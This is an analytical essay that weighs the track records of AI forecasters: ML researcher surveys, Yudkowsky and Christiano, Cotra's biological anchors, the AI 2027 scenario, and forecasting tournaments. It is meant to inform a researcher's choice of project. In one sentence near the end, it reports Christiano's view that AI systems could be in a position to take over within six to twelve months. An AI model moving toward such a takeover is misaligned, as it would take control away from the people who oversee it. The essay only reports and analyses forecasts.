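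Forecasts about games are harder to grade. In 2016, respondents expected that by 2026 AI would be able to play a randomly chosen new game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes. In 2022, respondents expected this by 2032. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The environments were made for the benchmark and are not a random sample of computer games, but the results suggest that the 2016 forecast was closer than the 2022 one.

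The researchers' most famous failure, on Angry Birds, may be partly due to a different problem, the way the forecasts were graded. Respondents first expected AI to beat the best players by about 2020, and later by 2024. But the question was whether a leading lab could build such a system within a year if it chose to, and the large labs have had little reason to try. An AI that can learn an unfamiliar game from scratch makes it plausible that they could, so the milestone could be feasible even though no one has reached it.

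The song and laundry milestones also lack a clear test. In 2025 AI-generated music topped a specialist Billboard chart of country downloads, where a few thousand sales can be enough, but the main Top 40 is much harder to reach. In its full wording, the laundry milestone requires a robot as good and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee. Checking this would take a timed comparison with shop staff, which a company's demonstration video doesn't provide.

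The maths results have made the predicted order look even worse. Within three years, AI reached the two milestones that the 2023 respondents had placed last, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still could not write a high-quality ML paper, which the respondents had expected sooner. In 2017, Slate Star Codex noted that AI researchers rated their own job the hardest on the list to automate, at around 80 years. It suggested vanity as one explanation, and another was that people see the difficulties of work they do every day but overlook those of work they have only read about. If the second explanation is right, ML researchers may judge the obstacles to automating research better than their forecasts for mathematics suggest.

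### How much weight the grading can bear

Alexander calls grading the milestones hard and subjective, and the tables are inconsistent. The 2016 table shows AI reaching human-level speech transcription in 2022 and reconstructing a scene from video in 2021, but the 2022 table lists both as unmet. Counting them as met would give the 2022 respondents 11 early milestones instead of nine.

The method of averaging also affects how accurate a forecast looks. Alexander praises the 2016 respondents for predicting that AI would be able to write high-school essays in exactly 2023, but the earlier post on Slate Star Codex gave their answer as ten years, or 2026. Adamczewski showed that, for the survey as a whole, there is more than one defensible way to turn individual answers into a single date.

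There are also far fewer independent tests than milestones. One advance in language models settled five questions, and whatever made AI good at mathematics settled the questions about both publishable theorems and the Millennium Prize problem. The record since 2022 may therefore amount to two big surprises, both in the same direction. That is reason to doubt distant dates for language and mathematics milestones, but too little evidence to calculate how many years to correct them by.

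None of this measures how accurate the best individual ML researchers are. Some respondents in 2016 were nearly certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100, and at least one of those groups will turn out to be badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues report a similar division about mathematics among LEAP's experts in 2025. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. We can't use ESPAI to identify the good forecasters in advance, because each respondent answers questions about only four tasks, few enough that some people will have done well by luck.

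Alexander warns against using a poor record to justify moving the forecast in the direction one already prefers. Someone who expects AI late will say that experts fall for hype, and someone who expects it soon will say that they are too attached to the status quo. In 2023, when the survey had recently been wrong in both directions, this was a strong argument for not adjusting its dates. The argument is weaker now for mathematics, where respondents' forecasts have been decades too late, but it still applies to physical tasks. The 2016 respondents expected robots to fold laundry by 2021, and nothing in the record suggests that they were too pessimistic about robots.

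The date of HLMI depends on the slowest tasks, which might include surgery or wiring a house. Respondents could therefore have predicted theorem proving decades too late and still be right about HLMI, or even have predicted it too early. Automating AI research depends mostly on coding, mathematics and writing, where AI has tended to advance faster than respondents recently forecast, and on choosing and designing research projects, where agents still struggled in 2026. Given this record, the researcher choosing between the tool and the theory has a reason to expect automated AI research sooner than a typical ML researcher does, but much less reason to move the 2047 date for HLMI.

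## How accurate have the safety community's forecasts been?

Forecasters in the safety community have been making predictions for more than 25 years, and some of their earliest were as bad as Simon's and Minsky's. That history is relevant to a researcher who is discouraged by the ML authors' record on mathematics and might trust the safety community instead.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected several of these in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought many readers were adopting this view because of who held it. He argued that they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

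Three of Garfinkel's six examples are forecasts about technology. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrongly guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected, also wrongly, that his own small team would build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third comes from a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small group finding a few deep insights and then, with little computing power, writing a program that could improve its own code. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. Nobody can mark Yudkowsky's prediction wrong until human-level AI exists, but AI companies have made their progress with enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the argument would suggest. (Hanson did no better on methods.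 He praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.)

Garfinkel's other examples are less relevant to Yudkowsky's forecasts of capabilities. Two are arguments about risk that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky found too convincing, and the third is Yudkowsky's apparent failure to learn from this record.

Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction. Garfinkel still counts it because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later prediction about AI, in that both express great confidence that a new technology would soon kill everyone. It seems to be fair evidence that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but it is much weaker evidence about the many other people in the safety community who now forecast AI.

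Garfinkel said that the examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* were cherry-picked and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had used the first examples that came to mind. He conceded that the essay hadn't properly supported its main claim about how much to defer, but stood by the charge of overconfidence. It is difficult to judge Yudkowsky's accuracy from a few bad predictions without knowing whether he made ten predictions in total or two hundred.

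Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to scoring people on their public statements. He argued that making big claims in a new field leads to a mixed record, and that most people without such a record never said anything bold enough to be wrong. He also argued that such scoring favours those who report their all-things-considered view over those who report an independent impression, which invites information cascades.

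Ngo therefore suggested correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence instead of ignoring him. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a claim a 90% probability and other alignment researchers give it 10%. Someone could halve his figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight and get 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10 = 20.5%. This is about twice the 10% they would assign without him, but Ngo thought a difference of that size wouldn't change many decisions. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed because Yudkowsky's views on which projects are worthwhile can differ from other people's by factors of thousands.

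Garfinkel answered that originality and accuracy are different. The first person to take an idea seriously may have done so because they were unusually confident before there was much evidence. Garfinkel's point matters more for an alignment researcher choosing between projects. She can credit Yudkowsky with showing her that AI might improve itself and still look elsewhere for the probability that it will do so within fifteen years.

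### The olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky did better in a later exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In November 2021 the two looked for a question to test their different views of AI progress, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he put the chance of an AI winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more.

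Christiano had started below 4% and raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. There was some confusion about the terms because both men had at first spoken of the end of 2025 rather than the July contest, as Christiano explained in a discussion of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The difference in dates did not matter, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

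Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit Yudkowsky would deserve if an AI won gold. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two forecasters by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1.

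Even updating by a factor of two is probably too much. Christiano agreed with a commenter that readers needn't update that much, since neither man had thought about the question for long and the result was weak evidence about their deeper disagreement. Theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and few companies had invested in it.

Both forecasts were also poor. Yudkowsky's 16% gets a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gets 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A reader set up a play-money market on the question, and another trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, which was still well above both men's estimates.

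The result also did not show that the safety community had forecast better than ML researchers. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a figure above 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would have agreed with him, but nobody had asked them. As late as mid-2025, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that the best general-purpose models could solve only two of the six problems on a similar American contest.

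Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the contests, and this forecast held up. Under his rule for choosing the hardest problem, that was problem three in 2024, which Google DeepMind's system failed to solve, though it solved problem six. In 2025 it was problem six, which neither company's model solved.

### Biological anchors

Before the contest, Christiano gave a 25% chance that by 2040 there would be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. At the time, the community's best-known model, which Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy in 2020, gave even odds by about 2050. The model estimates how much computation training such an AI would take, and then when a developer could afford that much.

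Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ computer operations per second. She then used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, to estimate how much computation training would take. The lowest anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds (32 years), or 10²⁴ operations. The highest assumes that developers must match all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations.

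Another anchor is based on the amount of information in the human genome. The remaining three assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimate the computation needed to train it from how much data smaller networks have needed. They differ in how long the AI must work on a task before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. Each training example takes far more computation if feedback comes only after days of work than if it comes after every word.

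Cotra gave these three neural-network anchors 65% of the weight, the evolution and genome anchors 10% each, and the childhood anchor 5%. She left the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

She then assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached about 1% of a large country's GDP. If the halving time for algorithms is also two and a half years, effective computation doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year. If training needs a thousand times more computation, which is about ten doublings, the forecast date moves nearly eight years later. The smallest and largest anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, which is about 43 years at this rate and longer once spending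 reaches its limit.

By 2023 developers had trained models using more than 10²⁴ operations without producing transformative AI, so the smallest anchor was too low, as Cotra had thought likely. The rest of the model is much harder to test. Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021, denying that we can estimate how much computation an artificial system needs from how much the brain uses. He pointed out that earlier forecasters had used similar comparisons to predict dates that passed without human-level AI.

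In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, a less demanding requirement than she had used before. She also thought models might get there by training mostly on short tasks, which favours the anchors that assume less training compute, and she had seen faster progress than she expected. In a 2023 discussion, she gave a median of about 13 years for AI that could do nearly all remote work.

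Cotra's forecast date moved by ten years in two years, mostly because she changed her mind about assumptions that the calculation couldn't settle. However, ESPAI's forecast of 2047 was close to her original date, although the two forecasts are for different milestones and nobody knows yet whether either is right.

### Two scenarios

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo described the next five years, year by year, in a post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander suggests in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that a reader who missed the post's date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the period.

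Kokotajlo's post correctly predicted several important developments more than a year before ChatGPT. It said that chatbots would become popular, that companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and that by the middle of the decade they would improve models by letting them run for longer before answering, as well as by making them bigger. Kokotajlo was wrong about the date of American restrictions on chip exports. He also expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but in 2022 Meta built a system that ranked in the top tenth of online players. AI propaganda, a major theme of the post, has been less effective than he feared.

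This is an impressive record, but it is hard to score. Kokotajlo wrote a story without attaching a probability to each event, so we can't check his calibration. Alexander was also working with Kokotajlo when he praised it. And people remember this scenario partly because so much of it came true, while few would now look up a 2021 scenario that had failed.

Its successor, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is easier to grade. It described AI companies automating coding and then building superintelligence during 2027. The group chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year. Their medians were later, which is possible because a forecast with a long tail can peak in one year and still have most of its probability after it. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time they published, and Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030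 for an AI that could outperform the best human coders.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened. Progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The largest benchmark shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, exceeding the scenario's forecast of $18 billion.

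The 65% depends on how the forecasters combined their results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Growth was at 104% of the pace in one of the group's original model runs.

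In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. This range isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so SWE-bench Verified, one of their worst misses, no longer counted.

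They acknowledged other failures. The biggest concerned how much the public cared about AI, which had hardly changed by one survey measure. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies and make computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign that it had. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was close to the measured gap of about four months.

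An outside check with less data reached a similar result. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, found that almost everything the scenario had dated to August had happened by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. The scenario was published at the start of April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six months, which is 83% of the predicted pace. The post also notes that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

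Almost all of the graded predictions concern the period before the scenario's most important claim. Someone who expected steady progress on benchmarks and rising revenue, followed by decades of slow work on the remaining problems, would have predicted much the same for 2025. The grading is therefore strong evidence against the view that AI progress would stall that year, but much weaker evidence about whether automated coding leads to superintelligence within months.

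### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, gives broader evidence because 421 people answered the same questions. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, they forecast where AI would be by the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior, with views common in the safety community. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

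OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open, so the table gives two starting scores where o3 made a large difference.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (ML engineering, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
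| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 percentage points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 too low for Cybench. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench answers thought the tasks would be hard, and many expected companies not to report high scores that might look dangerous. The RE-Bench match is a little lucky, because testers used only five of the seven tasks and hadn't tried some of the newest models.

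Forecasters did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

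The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters on, but they predicted benchmarks more accurately than judgements about what AI could do in practice.

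Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with short timelines tended to predict higher scores, but the larger disagreement was often over what the scores meant. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a forecaster who has argued that AGI is decades away, could expect similar benchmark results and still give very different dates, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward human-level AI.

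AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, the group's roughly accurate benchmark forecasts would put the world on track for HLMI in 2030. But the same reasoning would support the later dates, because the people who gave them were just as accurate. The survey shows that people in the safety community can forecast benchmarks a year ahead, but it doesn't help anyone choose between their dates for HLMI.

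Several well-known forecasters did well individually. Cotra came third, and among the AI Futures Project staff who let the organisers publish their names, Jonas Vollmer came tenth, Thomas Larsen sixteenth and Kokotajlo forty-first. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated the pace of progress. As Cotra's case shows, someone can be excellent at forecasting the next year and still have to move a long-range date by a decade.

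The survey's organisers repeated it for 2026 and added questions about how much AI speeds up research. Entries closed on January 25, and most of the answers will not be final until the year ends.

### Dates that keep moving

After publishing *AI 2027*, its authors lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them in 2026. The table shows Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder.

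| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in agentic coding, as measured by METR. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because he was very impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

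Good forecasters revise in both directions, but Kokotajlo's median for an event he expected within four years moved by about two years in eight months.

The medians also don't show how uncertain some of the group are. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead gave even odds by January 2029, about 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050. If the researcher choosing between the tool and the theory adopted Halstead's forecast, the two-year tool would have a 50% chance of being ready in time, for a value of 0.5. The fifteen-year theory would have between a 10% and 20% chance and, at three times the value, would be worth between 0.3 and 0.6. A forecast with a median only two years away can therefore leave the choice nearly undecided if its tail is long enough.

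In the newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Each of the November forecasters also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

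The main cause was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. That would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on AI's help with research. Three months earlier, they had thought this was one of the measures on which reality was furthest behind.

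Their own model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. They considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion. To produce a new date, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. But if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few simulations that happen to match may be a poor guide to what comes next. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

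METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at a factor of only 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

Others revised their forecasts in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could be in a position to take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many of these revisions followed from the same report, so they are not independent evidence. Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics.

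The prediction of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 can be scored in just over a year, long before ESPAI's 2047 forecast and before the alignment researcher could finish even the two-year tool. But it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments do slow it and 2027 passes without such a system, the forecasters could reasonably say that their condition was not met, while critics could suspect, also with reason, that the system would not have arrived even without the slowdown. The researcher could guard against this dispute by asking the forecasters now which results they expect by the middle of 2027 and how large a slowdown would excuse a miss.

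## Who did better when different groups answered the same questions?

ESPAI's respondents and AI Digest's survey respondents forecast different things at different times, so we can't tell from their records which group forecasts better. In 2022, the ESPAI respondents estimated when AI would reach milestones that were often years away. After language models had improved a great deal, the AI Digest respondents forecast scores twelve months ahead.

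Two forecasters' records can look very different just because one had harder questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance, but 0.25 on events with a 50% chance. This problem disappears if both forecasters answer the same questions, with the same wording, deadline and scoring, at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies of this kind that include questions about AI.

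### The 2022 tournament

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who answered 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). By mid-2025, 38 of those questions had known answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy.

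The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the experts as specialists in fields relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They count as domain experts only on questions in their own field, so a nuclear specialist is not a domain expert on AI. The institute did not draw its AI experts at random from conference authors, and people who study existential risk may hold views closer to the safety community's than to mainstream ML opinion.

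The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. Three of the questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
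| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, but the experts were less surprised on all four questions. Bayes' rule, which Christiano used to compare his olympiad forecast with Yudkowsky's, gives a rough idea of how much this should count. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts by

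(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65 to 1.

The four outcomes were not independent, because the general improvement of language models contributed to all of them. If we count them as a single test, the experts' advantage is closer to 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one question.

The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, but progress there was slower than either group expected. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

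Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, so no single group was right about one and wrong about the other. Perhaps specialists tend to expect faster progress in their own field than generalists do, which would make their forecasts more accurate than generalists' when the field speeds up and less accurate when it stalls. Two climate questions can't establish this, but they are a reason not to treat the AI results as proof of special insight.

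Domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

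### How well did simple trends do?

Individual participants generally did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. If a quantity rose from 10 to 12 last year, the first predicts 12 for next year and the second predicts 14. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

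The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of the algorithms' success to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicts more of the same will do well on such questions even if it contains no information about AI. The result is a good reason to check a forecast against the trend, but it doesn't show that trend lines predict AI benchmarks better than experts do.

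Forecasters also can't always tell which trend to extend. In a comparison published in October 2026, Todd says that many of his forecasts from early 2025 were too low because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the older trend and the newer one, and progress then followed the newer one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If progress is exponential, an improvement that raises a 2% score to 4% would raise a 10% score to 20%, whereas someone thinking in percentage points would expect 12%.

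### What the LEAP panel expected

The institute's second study, LEAP, began in 2025 and has a broader group of experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 23 of whom had top-rated papers at NeurIPS or ICLR. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute pays for accurate forecasts.

The computer scientists gave much the same answers as the economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small, so the comparisons could have missed real differences. Still, deferring to the panel's computer scientists would usually have led to about the same forecast as deferring to its economists.

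Events have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts. The table gives each group's median answer.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
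| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% | similar to experts | similar to experts | solved in September 2026 |

Experts underestimated FrontierMath scores only modestly at first. For the end of 2025, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their longer-range forecasts were much further off. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before that date.

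The AI Digest's respondents, whose results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, came much closer with 40%, although they answered about half a year before the LEAP panelists. This result favors a group with many members of the safety community, but the comparison is less fair than the shared benchmark and deadline suggest, because the two groups started from different scores. Some of the AI Digest's respondents already knew of o3's 24%, whereas the institute told LEAP panelists that the best score was 19%, which was Epoch AI's own measurement.

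A trend-line forecast can depend heavily on the last data point used. The best score on FrontierMath was 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those points reaches 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027. But the best score was still 19% in July 2025, when panelists were answering, and a line from June 2024 to July 2025 reaches only 27% and 60% on those dates. The experts' median forecasts of 31% and 55% are close to the second line, and even the first line was too low.

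Expert forecasts proved wrong sooner on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast at the end of 2025 that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference.

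The jump from 14% to 33% is less dramatic than it sounds because the relevant set had only 15 problems, according to a note below the institute's results. Four leading models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, two or three lucky solutions can make a forecast look years out of date.

METR's 80% time horizon is the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. When LEAP asked about it on April 20, 2026, the highest measured value was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year, and the increase was most of the growth that experts and superforecasters expected by then.

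These forecasts were also below the trend. One LEAP expert had interpreted METR's earlier results as showing four- to tenfold growth a year, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes that range as likely to contain the true rate. Growth at those rates from 1.5 hours in April would reach between 3.9 and 7.4 hours by the end of December. Todd predicted 6 hours, and in October thought that forecast was on track.

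On the Millennium Prize question, everyone did about equally badly, so the result gives almost no reason to trust one group over another. The written explanations in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) are more informative. Many people who gave high probabilities cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and that the result would come within a year or a year and a half. People who gave low probabilities mostly ignored or dismissed his remark.

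The Navier–Stokes proof came 20 months after Hassabis's remark, but it came from OpenAI, so the panelists who believed him got nearly the right date partly for the wrong reason. Some low forecasts also had little to do with AI's abilities. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many panelists thought this ruled out a resolution by 2027 whatever AI did.

### Were company leaders right?

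Todd compared a wider range of forecasters over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were generally the only ones who had been too optimistic, though not by much. When the leaders predicted something would happen in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

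The large gap between superforecasters and experts appears mainly in the XPT. On the LEAP questions in the table, the two groups' forecasts were much closer to each other than to the outcome. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that figure by July.

Most forecasters expected AI to have had little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The same people could therefore underestimate what AI would be able to do and still accurately predict how much it would change the economy.

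Company leaders made public statements, usually without probabilities, instead of answering the same questions as the other groups, so graders have to choose which statements to count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

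The ledger records the most widely publicized predictions, which probably include the most extreme ones, and it counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss. Todd would treat that as a fairly good forecast. The length of the delay is more useful to an alignment researcher than a count of hits, but it is hard to apply to long forecasts. A five-year forecast means five to six years if leaders' predictions can come true up to a year late, but five to fifteen if they can take up to three times as long as predicted. The record of six-month predictions fits both rules, and the difference could determine whether it is worth starting work on a theory that would take fifteen years to develop.

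### Skill or a lucky lean

A group can do well in a period of fast progress just because it always expects fast progress. Suppose progress over three years is equally likely to be faster or slower than most people expect, and two groups with no skill answer four questions about it. One group always leans fast and the other always leans slow. If the questions are independent, the fast group has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four. If one underlying trend decides every question, it has a 1 in 2 chance of winning them all, however many questions are asked.

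To distinguish skill from a general tendency to predict high or low, we need to know whether forecasters can tell which abilities will improve most. In this invented example, two forecasters predict how many percentage points AI will gain on each of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Actual gain | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 35 |
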